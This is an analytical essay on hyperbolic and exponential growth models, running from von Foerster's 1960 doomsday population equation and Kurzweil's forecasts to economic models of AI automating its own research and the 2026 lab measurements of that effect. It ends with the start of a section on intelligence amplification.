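Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population down, and the simplest version of that assumption gives the logistic curve. It fits fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes quite well. But flies can only compete, whereas people can talk to each other. Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that creatures that communicate can form larger and larger coalitions, until a game theorist could treat the whole population as "a single person playing a two-person game with nature as its opponent". A bigger coalition should play better. So they assumed that productivity, by which they meant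 the birth rate minus the death rate, rises with numbers:

productivity = a₀N^(1/k), so dN/dt = a₀N^(1+1/k).

This is the hyperbolic equation with e = 1/k. They then collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to the 1950s and let the data choose the constants. The result was

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

which missed the estimates by about 7% on average. Since k came out at 0.99, e is about 1.01, and the growth rate rises almost exactly in proportion to the population, as at the third bank.

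The exact date of 13 November was a joke. It was von Foerster's birthday, and although the formula does point to mid-November, the paper gives an error of plus or minus five and a half years, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explained in Gibbs's *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (2026).

The assumption about the coalition connects the growth curve directly to the idea of one mind, since it explains runaway growth by saying that humanity increasingly acts as a single player. The good fit doesn't confirm this, though, because other assumptions lead to the same curve. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, derived it from two equations without any coalition. Let F stand for accumulated knowledge, technology and infrastructure. Population grows at a rate proportional to F, and F grows at a rate proportional to the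 number of people:

dN/dt = FN/c₁ and dF/dt = NF/c₂.

Both right-hand sides contain the same product NF, so F and N rise in step, and F equals a constant plus a multiple of N. Substituting that into the first equation gives

dN/dt = N/T + N²/C,

where T and C are constants. For a small population the first term dominates and growth is exponential. For a large one the second term takes over and growth is hyperbolic with e = 1.

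In *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution* (2007), the Belgian cybernetician Francis Heylighen quotes a model by the Russian historian Andrey Korotayev that starts from the S-curve. Population grows logistically toward a ceiling that depends on technology, but more people produce more technology, which keeps raising the ceiling.

These equations would fit rivals who copy each other's looms and plows just as well as they would fit partners. The data that von Foerster and his colleagues used also cover two world wars, when humanity was clearly not acting as one. The curve supports at most collective intelligence, which is the weakest sense of "one mind".

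### How the formula did

| Year | Formula (billions) | UN estimate (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |

The date has passed. TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026) put the population at about 8.3 billion in October. With the exponent rounded to 1, the formula gives about minus three trillion people for early December.

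For three decades the formula's predictions were too low. Medicine and sanitation were cutting death rates while birth rates stayed high, and the actual growth rate climbed above 2% a year in the 1960s before falling. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) dates the end of the hyperbolic trend to 1970, while the historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula began to lose accuracy only around 1993.

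Both dates are defensible. Around 1995 the formula matched the real population to within about 1%, but only because the two curves were crossing. The formula implied growth of 3.1% a year, while the real rate was about 1.5%. Checking the growth rate would have revealed the failure some twenty years earlier than checking the population size.

According to Cohen, growth slowed because people chose to have fewer children, which von Foerster hadn't allowed for. Women had an average of 3.3 births in 1990 and 2.3 in 2024, according to IISD's *Global population to peak this century*. By September 2026 the rate had probably dropped below the level that keeps a population constant, according to an analysis reported in IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate?* (2026). The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) gave an 80% chance that world population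 will peak this century, up from about 30% a decade earlier. Its central forecast is a peak of about 10.3 billion in the 2080s.

Even if nobody had wanted smaller families, population growth would have fallen below the curve at about the same time. The fastest-growing countries on record, such as Kenya around 1980, grew by roughly 4% a year. The formula's growth rate passes that level in 2002 and reaches 99% a year one year before doomsday, which is faster than humans can reproduce.

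Time (1960) reported that von Foerster didn't really believe in an infinite population. The paper ends by recommending a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would keep the birth rate level with the death rate, perhaps through heavy taxes on families with more than two children. Rocha (2026), who had discussed the paper with von Foerster, says in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation* that he wanted to show how hopeless it is to forecast a self-regulating system by extending its past. The regulation did arrive, but apart from China's strict birth limits, it came mostly from couples deciding separately rather than from a single decision-maker.

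The paper's most impressive claim was that earlier rulers could have predicted doomsday from the population figures of their own time: Charlemagne to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. If that is right, population growth had followed the hyperbola for over a thousand years before anyone noticed.

Yakovenko's results make this doubtful. He plotted 1/N against time using population estimates from 10,000 BCE to 2023. On such a plot, a hyperbola with e = 1 becomes a straight line falling to zero. He found such a line only from about 1700 to 2000, which would reach zero in 2030. The earlier data fit a much slower curve with its singularity in 3130, so a forecast made from them in Elizabeth I's time would have been off by eleven centuries. Estimates of ancient populations are rough enough to allow either reading, so the hyperbolic pattern may have lasted only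 about three hundred years, starting around the Industrial Revolution, rather than two thousand.

Yakovenko then smoothed the curve to remove the singularity and predicted that population would instead peak at 8.23 billion in 2030. TechSpot's figure is already above that, and population is still growing. (He used World Bank data, which run slightly lower than the UN's, but probably not by enough to make the prediction correct.) Evidently, a curve can match three centuries of data and still be wrong about the next two years. This can happen because, according to *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024), the date at which a fitted hyperbola becomes infinite is practically unrelated to the limits that will slow the real process.

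### Kurzweil's exponential

Kurzweil's forecast of a singularity in 2045 relies mainly on exponential growth, which never reaches infinity, so the date is the year in which a curve crosses a level he considers high enough.

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Kurzweil argued that the rate of progress doubles every decade. On that assumption, the first decade of this century brings 20 years of progress at the year 2000's pace, the second brings 40, the tenth brings 10,240, and the whole century brings about 20,000. He gave the usual reason, that technology helps to make more technology. His example in Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004) was the computer, which engineers once designed on paper and now design on other computers.

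His best data are on the price of computing. The number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys rose roughly exponentially, or somewhat faster, for a century, across five kinds of hardware: electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He found similar curves for computer memory, DNA sequencing and Internet traffic.

To get from there to 2045, he estimated that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ calculations per second, and ten billion brains 10²⁶. He expected that by the mid-2040s, a single year's production of computing power would exceed that total about a billion times over. He also expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second by around 2020. A $700 graphics card of that year performed about 3 × 10¹³ standard arithmetic operations per second, so the forecast was too high by a factor of a few hundred. The gap is smaller if we count the lower-precision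 arithmetic that AI programs use. On a curve that doubles every year or two, an error of that size makes the forecast about a decade too early, which is fairly accurate for one made in 2005. Other parts of his argument are harder to defend than the hardware forecast. The neuroscientist David Linden objected that Kurzweil confuses collecting data with understanding it. Genome sequencing, for instance, improved exponentially, while knowledge of what genes do grew far more slowly.

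A more common objection is that real growth is logistic, and that Kurzweil has mistaken the first half of an S-curve for an exponential. The physicist Theodore Modis, who has made this objection for over twenty years, argues that a logistic process can grow only by about another factor of 100 once it reaches the apparent "knee".

Kurzweil has a good reply, because S-curves are part of his theory. Each kind of hardware levels off, but then engineers move to another kind. When vacuum tubes stopped getting smaller and cheaper, transistors replaced them, and the overall trend in computing has continued for a hundred years. But each switch depended on a successor that happened to be available, and other technologies have not had one. Airliners got rapidly faster from the 1920s to the 1950s, and since then, apart from Concorde and its short-lived Soviet rival, they have cruised at about the same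 speed. A series of S-curves can add up to a long exponential trend, but nothing guarantees that it will.

### Milestones

Kurzweil also wanted to show that acceleration is much older than computers, and for this he used data from Modis. Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, describes how he took lists of the most important events in the history of the universe from thirteen sources and merged them into 28 "canonical" milestones, most of them clusters of related events. He assumed that a milestone's importance equals the complexity it adds multiplied by the length of the quiet period that follows. If I is the importance and ΔT the time until the next milestone, the added complexity is

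ΔC = I/ΔT.

He also assumed that all 28 are equally important, so I is constant and the gaps between the dates are the only data. The later gaps are far shorter, and a graph of them rises very steeply toward the present.

The same pattern of shrinking gaps also appears when people remember recent events in more detail. A woman of 70 who lists the turning points in her life might name a move abroad 32 years ago, a divorce 16 years ago, a new career 8 years ago, an operation 4 years ago, a grandchild 2 years ago and a bad fall last year. Each gap is about half the one before, so extrapolating from her list would put a singularity in her life at about the present.

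In *2006* (2007), the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber listed historical events so that the time remaining until a singularity, around 2040, halves with each entry. He measured that time in human lifetimes of about 80 years and allowed each date an error of about 10%. Modern humans began spreading out of Africa 512 lifetimes before 2040, people invented the bow and arrow 256 lifetimes before it and agriculture 128 before it, and the first high civilizations and writing appeared 64 before it. The later entries are weaker. The entry for 2000, half a lifetime before 2040, is the dismantling of many nuclear weapons after the Cold War, which few historians would rank with the invention of writing. Schmidhuber himself has suggested that such patterns may only reflect how people allocate memory to the past.

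Other lists lead to similar dates. The Russian physicist Alexander Panov divided the history of life into phases, each 2.67 times shorter than the one before. Because the phases shrink by a fixed factor, their total length has a limit, 1.6 times the length of the first phase. If the first phase lasted 2.5 billion years, the total can't exceed 4 billion, however many phases there are. Panov published the series around 2004, the year in which it reaches its limit.

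Korotayev (2017), in *The 21st Century Singularity and Mathematical Modeling of the Planetary History*, fitted a hyperbola to the milestones that Kurzweil had used. If x is the number of years before 2029, new milestones arrive at a rate of

2.054 / x^1.003 per year.

The formula accounts for 99.89% of the variation in the data. He also refitted Panov's list, which moved its singularity to 2027. These fits are less impressive than they sound. The rate is very close to 2/x, so a milestone 10,000 years before the singularity should be followed by another about 5,000 years later, and the next another 2,500 years after that. Each entry is therefore about half as far back as the previous one, which is the same rule the woman of 70 followed.

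Defenders of the lists reply that several people found the pattern separately. Nazaretyan (2017), in *Mega-History and the Twenty-First Century Singularity Puzzle*, noted that Australian, Russian and American researchers had independently calculated dates near the middle of this century. But they all looked back from about the same moment and drew on histories written in the same few decades, which is enough to make their results agree if the pattern comes from memory. A list drawn up in 1750 would be a much better test. If its gaps also pointed to the twenty-first century, the pattern would be hard to dismiss, but if they pointed to about 1800, the memory explanation would be right. Population figures don't have this problem because researchers don't choose which people to count.

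In *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (2018), Korotayev argued that there is no reason to predict an enormous acceleration around the singular date, and that it more likely marks an inflection point, after which change gradually slows. World population growth has slowed in this way.

Modis fitted a logistic curve to his 28 milestones and concluded that complexity is now growing about as fast as it ever will. By his reckoning, an exponential trend should have produced five more milestones in the twenty years or so after he compiled the list, but he has seen none. The logistic curve predicts the next two for around 2033 and 2078.

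This is a fair test, but the result depends on who counts the milestones. Somebody else might have included smartphones, gene editing or AI systems that prove famous theorems. Modis's objection to Kurzweil thus has the same weakness as Kurzweil's argument. His logistic curve is also symmetrical, which implies that complexity should take as long to fade as it took to build up. In 2002 Modis inferred from this that the universe is roughly halfway through its life, but 28 dates are too few to support such a large conclusion.

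### World output

Economic output is a better measure than milestones, at least for recent centuries. In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (2001), Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette found that world population and output had both grown faster than exponentially, and that both trends pointed to a singularity in 2052, give or take ten years. They expected a change to a new kind of behavior rather than an infinite economy, and thought the change might already have begun.

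Until about 1800, most people lived near subsistence, and extra food mostly led to population growth. World output was therefore roughly proportional to population, so it is unsurprising that the two series followed similar curves.

This also suggests why the acceleration stopped. In the old loop, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. Once richer families began to have fewer children, the extra output raised incomes instead. The world economy grew by about 5% a year in the 1960s and has grown by about 3% a year recently. Heylighen suggested that hyperbolic growth had simply moved from population to "human potential", though he admitted that this is difficult to quantify. One obvious measure is income per person, but its growth has also slowed since the 1960s. Some economists think that AI able to do research could restart the acceleration, because extra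 output could then produce more inventors again.

David Roodman, an economist then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, made the most careful hyperbolic model of output in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). He used estimates of gross world product from 10,000 BCE to 2019 and included random shocks, so that a plague or a lucky century could push the economy off its path for a long time. The model allowed for exponential growth (e = 0), but the best fit had e well above zero, and the median date for infinite output was 2047. Roodman didn't believe output would become infinite. He took the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than most economists assume, and showed that the same kind of feedback can end in a collapse once a model includes exhaustible natural resources. Growth in recent decades has been surprisingly slow by the model's standards.

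The early figures are the least reliable, because nobody recorded world output in 5000 BCE and scholars estimate it largely from population, which they also have to estimate. Hanson had earlier fitted similar data with a series of separate exponentials, in which the economy doubled about every quarter of a million years under foraging, every thousand years under farming and every fifteen years under industry. With data this sparse, a smooth hyperbola and a few sudden jumps in growth rate look much alike, but they lead to different forecasts. The hyperbola reaches infinity at a specific date, while the jumps imply only that another one could come, and Hanson's three modes are very little evidence for predicting it.

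In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus used modern statistics, mostly American, instead of ancient data. He asked what these statistics would look like if computers were about to cause explosive growth. He defined a singularity as a large acceleration in growth, whether or not the growth formula reaches infinity at a finite date.

His answer depended on how far computing can substitute for everything else in the economy. Computing gets cheaper very fast, but most other things don't. If computing can replace nearly all of them, it comes to make up most of the economy, which then grows at roughly the same pace as computing. If it can't, the slow parts limit overall growth. A restaurant still needs a cook however cheap its bookkeeping gets, and the bookkeeping becomes a smaller share of its costs.

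Nordhaus proposed several tests of whether an economy is approaching a singularity. Consumers should spend a growing share of their money on information goods, a growing share of national income should go to the owners of capital, and productivity growth should speed up. Most of the tests came out negative. A few trends, including capital's rising share of income, were moving in the predicted direction, but at their recent pace they would have needed about a century to reach the levels associated with explosive growth in his model.

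His figures end in the mid-2010s, before AI models could write programs or prove theorems, so they are little help in judging how far such models can replace people now. But the tests are easy to repeat, because government statisticians publish most of the numbers every year. The tests also track changes in the structure of the economy, so they could give some warning before growth speeds up.

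## The feedback loop: when intelligence improves intelligence

People did the inventing behind all of these growth curves. More food supported more inventors, and better computers helped engineers design the next ones, but the engineers stayed about as clever as before. An intelligence explosion needs a feedback loop in which AI does the research that improves AI. Each generation would be better at research than the last, but the next improvement is usually harder to find, and the outcome depends on which effect is larger.

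### Good's argument and its missing step

Good published the argument in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It takes him two sentences. As premises, it goes:

1. An ultraintelligent machine can far surpass every intellectual activity of any human, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
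4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

The first three steps are hard to dispute, since they mostly follow from the definition. The fourth doesn't follow from them. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10% better, which designs one that is 5% better, and the gain keeps halving. Every machine is better than its designer, but none is more than about 21% better than the first. A 2018 post on the blog of CITP, Princeton's center for technology policy, made this objection by comparing machine design to chess, where extra computing power brings diminishing returns.

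In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers tried to fill the gap. He argues that there will be human-level AI, that it will soon lead to AI+, which is smarter than the smartest human, and that AI+ will soon lead to AI++, which is as far beyond the smartest human as that human is beyond a mouse. Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", such as a disaster or a decision to stop.

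The last step relies on what Chalmers called a proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a machine that is 10% smarter than its designer can always build one 10% smarter than itself, a hundred generations multiply intelligence by nearly 14,000. Chalmers knew that the thesis might be false and listed diminishing returns among the obstacles. The thesis also doesn't specify how long each generation would take, and at ten years each, a hundred generations would take a thousand years.

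### Solomonoff's four years

In 1985, Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, proposed a model in which AI's growth becomes infinite within a finite time. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, credits him with the first discussion of such hyperbolic growth in self-improving AI. The philosopher Toby Ord explains a simple version of the model in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026).

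Suppose engineers double the speed of computers every two years, and AI programs running on those computers then take over the engineering. The first doubling takes the programs two years. They then run twice as fast, so they finish the next doubling in one year, the one after in six months, and so on. All the doublings together take four years. Computer speed here grows in the same way as the money in the third savings account.

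Solomonoff's model assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work, but in chip research the work has increased. The economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that keeping Moore's law on schedule took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. They found the same pattern in farming and drug development. If each doubling took twice as much work as the one before, the added work would exactly cancel the programs' extra speed, and every doubling would take two years.

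### The condition for a runaway

Economists combine the two effects in one number, r, the returns to research effort. Let A be the ability of AI and R all the research effort so far, and suppose that

A = R^r.

To double A, R has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last. But if AI does all the research, effort per year grows in step with A, and the workforce gets through twice as much work per year after each doubling. Each doubling therefore takes

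2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before.

Suppose the first doubling takes a year. With r = 2, the next three take about 0.71, 0.5 and 0.35 years, and infinitely many doublings fit into about 3.4 years. With r = 1, every doubling takes a year, which is ordinary exponential growth. With r = 0.5, the first four doublings take 1, 2, 4 and 8 years, so AI is 16 times better after 15 years and the next doubling takes another 16.

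Machines do all the research in every one of these cases, including the last, where progress slows down. Full automation is therefore not enough for an explosion. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make this point against Good in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Even if r is above 1, it cannot stay there forever, because AI will eventually reach physical limits.

### Estimates of r

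Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r in 2025 by comparing how fast AI algorithms had improved with how fast the number of researchers had grown. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report these estimates for three subfields of AI. The central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, which would mean a runaway. But the 90% ranges are wide (0.73 to 2.1, 0.38 to 2.7 and 1.07 to 3.2), and two of the three include values at which progress slows down.

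Chan and his co-authors, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior staff from OpenAI and Anthropic, worked out what the average of the central estimates would imply. Better software currently halves the computing power needed to train a model of given ability about every 4.5 months. After full automation, each halving would take 76% as long as the last, and progress would be ten times faster than today after about 17 months. If the pattern continued, the rate of progress would become infinite two months later, which is one reason the authors don't trust the model that far.

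There is something odd in these numbers. The calculation uses a slightly more general formula,

dA/dt = A^(1−β) E^λ, with r = λ/β,

where E is the research effort at a given moment. The average estimate of λ is 1.40, so twice as many researchers make progress about 2.6 times as fast. Economists normally assume that doubling the researchers less than doubles the pace, because people duplicate one another's work. Computing power grew along with staff over the same years, so the estimate may credit researchers with gains that really came from chips. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this as a reason that the true r may be lower. They also give reasons that it may be higher. For example, most estimates leave out improvements that developers make to a model after its main training run.

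Setting λ to 1 and keeping r the same would delay the tenfold speed-up by only about six months, from 17 months to about 23. An r below 1, which is also consistent with the data, would prevent the speed-up.

Besides improving its own software, AI could help design better chips and build more of them. Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, put the chance that software alone could sustain accelerating progress at about 50%. It gave about 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. These are judgments rather than measurements. The feedback loops that seem most likely to work are also slower, because building a chip factory takes years, while a better AI model can start doing research almost immediately.

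*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several loops together, including one in which a richer economy pays for more research. In a simple simulation, automating all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors made growth infinite within six years. Trammell and Korinek, however, concluded in their review of the economics of advanced AI that automating research alone would speed up a transformation of the economy but might not cause one, whereas automating production would raise growth dramatically.

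### How fast AI is growing already

Genewein and colleagues estimate the current growth in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for how efficiently algorithms use it. They multiply three yearly growth factors: 1.5 for computing power per dollar, 2.5 for spending on hardware and about 3 for algorithms. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10. At that rate, effective compute would grow ten-billion-fold in a decade. They warn that each factor is uncertain and that multiplying them compounds the errors.

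Little of this growth needs a feedback loop. The growth in spending is the easiest part to explain, but it would also be the hardest to sustain, since ten years at 2.5 times a year would multiply hardware budgets by about 9,500. The software loop affects only the factor of 3. Effective compute also isn't the same as ability. If each step in ability takes ten times as much effective compute as the last, tenfold growth every year produces one step a year.

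In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse use similar trends to make an argument that doesn't depend on r. The world's total research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the thinking AI does grows more than 500 times as fast. AI contributed little to the total at first, so its growth hardly mattered. Once AI does about as much research as people do, the total will start to grow at something like AI's rate. This could give the world a century of technical progress in a decade. Progress would jump to a faster pace rather than keep accelerating, and the faster pace would last only as long as AI's own growth did.

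### Chips, deadlines and leftover tasks

The simple model treats labor as the only input to research. But AI researchers also need computing power, because they usually test an idea by training a model. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI spent about 90% of its research computing on experiments and 10% on the final training of its models. If AI researchers had ideas a thousand times faster but had the same number of chips, most of those ideas would have to wait to be tested.

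How much the shortage of chips matters depends on how large the experiments must be. An idea that works in a small model sometimes fails in a large one. If test runs have to grow in proportion to the largest models, Chan and colleagues say the limited evidence suggests that software alone couldn't produce an intelligence explosion. More efficient algorithms wouldn't help, since they would reduce the computing power needed for the tests and the final models in the same proportion. If researchers can instead learn what they need from small tests, the shortage may hardly matter. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well labor can replace computing power in AI research, but their results were inconclusive.

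Tasks that AI can't do could also slow the feedback loop, though nobody has good data on which tasks those will be. Jones (2025) modeled research as a set of tasks and found that the speed-up depends on the share that AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks delay the others. In the harshest case, if AI does 90% of the work instantly and people do the other 10% at the old speed, research goes only ten times faster. Davidson and colleagues found that such bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation keeps spreading quickly enough.

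AI could also get much better at some things without getting better at most. Programs that speed up calculations on a chip are easy to check, so AI can try thousands of versions and keep the best. But a program that already runs at half the chip's maximum speed can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to cause "growth spurts" that stall when the easy parts are done. They also consider a runaway in which AI gets ever better at AI research but not at other work, so the wider economy hardly changes.

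*Lossy self-improvement*, from the newsletter Interconnects, predicts that this friction will prevent runaway self-improvement. It expects AI models to become central to AI development, but with increasing waste and repetition as companies add computing power and agents.

Ord objects that AI improves in rounds, each lasting as long as it takes to design, train and test the next system. The largest training runs can now last three months or more. If rounds have any minimum length, only finitely many fit before a given date, so ability can't become infinite by then. A true singularity requires rounds to shrink toward zero fast enough that infinitely many fit into a finite time. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, whose 2025 model of a software explosion is one of the main ones, considered AI that keeps shortening its own training but didn't claim this could continue indefinitely.

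Growth can still be extremely fast without a singularity. Suppose each round of improvement takes three months and adds the square of the current ability. Starting from 1, ability goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million, all within 15 months. The curve never becomes vertical, but the difference would hardly matter to people living through it. Ord thinks this kind of growth, faster than exponential but without a singularity, is the default if the loop is strong enough to accelerate at all.

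### Thorstad's case against the hypothesis

The philosopher David Thorstad's *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) answers Chalmers and Bostrom directly. He disputes the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than an average human. This would require growth that keeps accelerating for a long time. Such growth is rare, so he thinks the claim's defenders need unusually strong evidence, and he finds that they have offered very little.

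He gives several reasons to expect the opposite. Good ideas get harder to find, as Bloom's team showed. One slow part of a process can hold back the rest. Chips run into physical limits. Even exponential growth in computing power tends to produce only steady gains in performance. Chess programs, for example, need many times more computing power for each equal increase in their rating.

The chess example is weaker than it looks because chess ratings are logarithmic, with each 400 points multiplying a player's odds of winning by ten. A program that gains 400 points every decade therefore makes linear progress in rating but exponential progress in odds. Ord points out that both descriptions are correct and that intelligence has no agreed scale. Without one, it is also unclear what the other side means by "orders of magnitude more intelligent."

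The argument that ideas get harder to find doesn't settle the matter either, since r already accounts for this. It can still be above 1 as long as AI researchers improve faster than the problems get harder. But Thorstad can fairly reply that the ranges for r include values below 1, and that a few years of rapid growth in computing power are a poor guide to what happens when the number of chips stays fixed. Chan and colleagues agree that physical limits exist but say that nobody knows how far away they are.

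Thorstad makes a persuasive case against Good's "unquestionably" and against treating the proportionality thesis as obvious, but he hasn't shown that the loop must be weak. Even a runaway that stopped after two years would fall short of the hypothesis as he defines it, and it might still leave AI far ahead of people.

### What the companies measured in 2026

By late 2026, the large AI companies were publishing figures on how much of their research AI does. Anthropic published its figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), and OpenAI published two reports called *Research acceleration* (September and November 2026). Google DeepMind reported its figures in October, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes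 the results of a study that Anthropic commissioned from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models.

| Who measured | What they measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Share of its AI research and development that Claude led, under high-level human supervision | 1% in March, 26% in August |
| OpenAI | Share of research tasks worth two to four hours of a person's time that agents finished unaided | 23% in March, 46% in October |
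| Google DeepMind | Growth of its internal index of AI capability | Steady, with no significant speed-up |
| METR, on Anthropic | Pace of progress on benchmarks | Two years' worth in one year |

Anthropic's figure is the most striking and among the hardest to interpret. It is an estimate that relies on ratings by the company's own models, and it measures who led the work rather than how much faster the work went. The share can also rise without Claude replacing anybody. If people do 100 units of work and Claude adds 35 units of experiments that nobody would otherwise have bothered to run, Claude leads 26% of the total. Claude's actual contribution may be far greater than in this example, but the percentage alone can't show whether it is.

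OpenAI's success rate is closer to a test of ability, but it covers only the tasks that researchers chose to hand over, and that choice changes as they learn what agents are good at. The rate also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. At a 46% success rate, agents still need people constantly. If failures were independent, a project of ten such tasks would succeed without help about once in 2,400 attempts. In September, OpenAI said it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but these job titles don't show how strong the feedback loop is.

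A feedback loop should speed up AI progress, and Google DeepMind measured that progress. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its latest model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organizational investment. In a later interview, published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026).

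The two statements are easier to reconcile than they look. If ideas keep getting harder to find, steady progress takes more and more effort, and AI could be supplying the extra effort. Anthropic has said that better AI was key to keeping up its current pace. People also use "recursive self-improvement" to mean anything from AI giving any help with AI research to a fully automatic loop. In a METR research note (2026), two members of Cunningham's group found the term so confused that they avoided using it in a technical sense.

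Of the four studies, only METR's study of Anthropic both found faster progress and tried to explain it. It attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, with "substantial uncertainty". Taken literally, that figure means AI raised the pace to about 1.8 times what it had been. Outsiders can't check the calculation because Anthropic redacted the most useful evidence, saying it might help competitors. Salvaggio also noted that the company was about to go public.

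Other figures from Anthropic are much larger. Its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and its staff estimated in the spring that AI made them about four times as productive. The figures cover different periods, so they don't give an exact conversion rate, but they suggest that a large gain in code leads to a smaller gain in research and a still smaller one in actual progress.

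### Is the loop strong enough?

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam accepts that AI already helps improve itself, but he argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the loop would have to be "roughly 5–10× stronger" just to sustain itself. His chart of the loop's strength cites the model by Cunningham and colleagues, who estimate a much smaller gap.

They measure ability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. On past trends, tripling the efficiency of algorithms adds about seven points. Research effort and efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, so r is about 1, and getting the next tripling on schedule takes about three times as much effort. For AI to supply that increase by itself, each point must raise research productivity by about 15%, which compounds to roughly a tripling over seven points. They estimate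 the actual gain at about 9% a point, or a factor of only 1.9 over seven points. The loop therefore isn't sustaining itself, but making it less than twice as strong would be enough, and they think it is getting stronger.

Naam's range does follow from another method in the same paper. According to older estimates, one extra point of ability has the same effect as running roughly 15 to 35% more copies of the AI model. The effect on research as a whole is that percentage multiplied by the share of research spending that goes to running AI models. If that share is a tenth, each point raises research productivity by only 1.5 to 3%, which is five to ten times too little. Naam may have assumed something like this. No company has published the share, and Cunningham and colleagues say there is almost no data on it.

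The 9% is also uncertain, because it comes from reports of how much faster AI makes engineers. The 15% threshold depends on how fast algorithms improve, and published estimates range from threefold to tenfold a year. With tenfold improvement, the threshold drops to about 7%, and the loop would already be strong enough. METR's note calls the calibration "very loose" and does not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

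Naam's follow-up, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence* (2026), cited OpenAI's own data as further evidence. The company's researchers used 124 times as many tokens (the small chunks of text that AI models read and write) per person, but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. This is good evidence that activity is a poor measure of output, but weaker evidence that AI contributes little. The number of experiments depends heavily on how many chips each researcher gets, and AI could have made the experiments much better without greatly increasing their number. Naam also doubts that running millions of agents in parallel would overcome diminishing returns.

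The size of the gap should change as companies hand over more of the work. By the method behind Naam's range, the loop would sustain itself once about half of research spending went to running AI models, using the higher estimate of what a point is worth. On the lower estimate, even the whole budget would barely be enough. In July 2026, OpenAI said that the share of its research computing that went to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. It would help a great deal to know whether the share rose from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%.

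## Amplifying one person: tools, human-AI teams and brain interfaces

A self-improving AI would need people less with each round of improvement, whereas intelligence amplification is meant to keep them in charge. The idea of amplification is older than the personal computer, and its founders already differed on how much to leave to the person.

### Three early designs

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby supplied the name "intelligence amplifier" in *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* (1956), which started from an analogy with muscle. A workman produces about a tenth of a horsepower but may control a thousand, 10,000 times as much. An amplifier with the same ratio for thinking would give its user an IQ of a million.

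To show that such a device was possible, Ashby argued that solving a problem means selecting the answer from all the possible answers. Producing candidates is easy. The equation cos²x + sin²x = 1 takes about 73 binary digits to write down, and if you read the left and right turns of colliding air molecules as digits, the equation appears in every cubic centimeter of air more than 100,000 times a second. A child who doodles the equation isn't a mathematician, because the child would just as readily doodle that the sum equals 2.

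A person can amplify selection by doing it in two stages. A gardener chooses a sieve, and the sieve then separates out the stones. Ashby also measured the gain, counting a choice among N equally likely options as log₂N bits. Someone who knows two plumbers and decides to call Green makes a 1-bit selection. His secretary then finds Green's number among 50,000 in the directory, which is a 15.6-bit selection.

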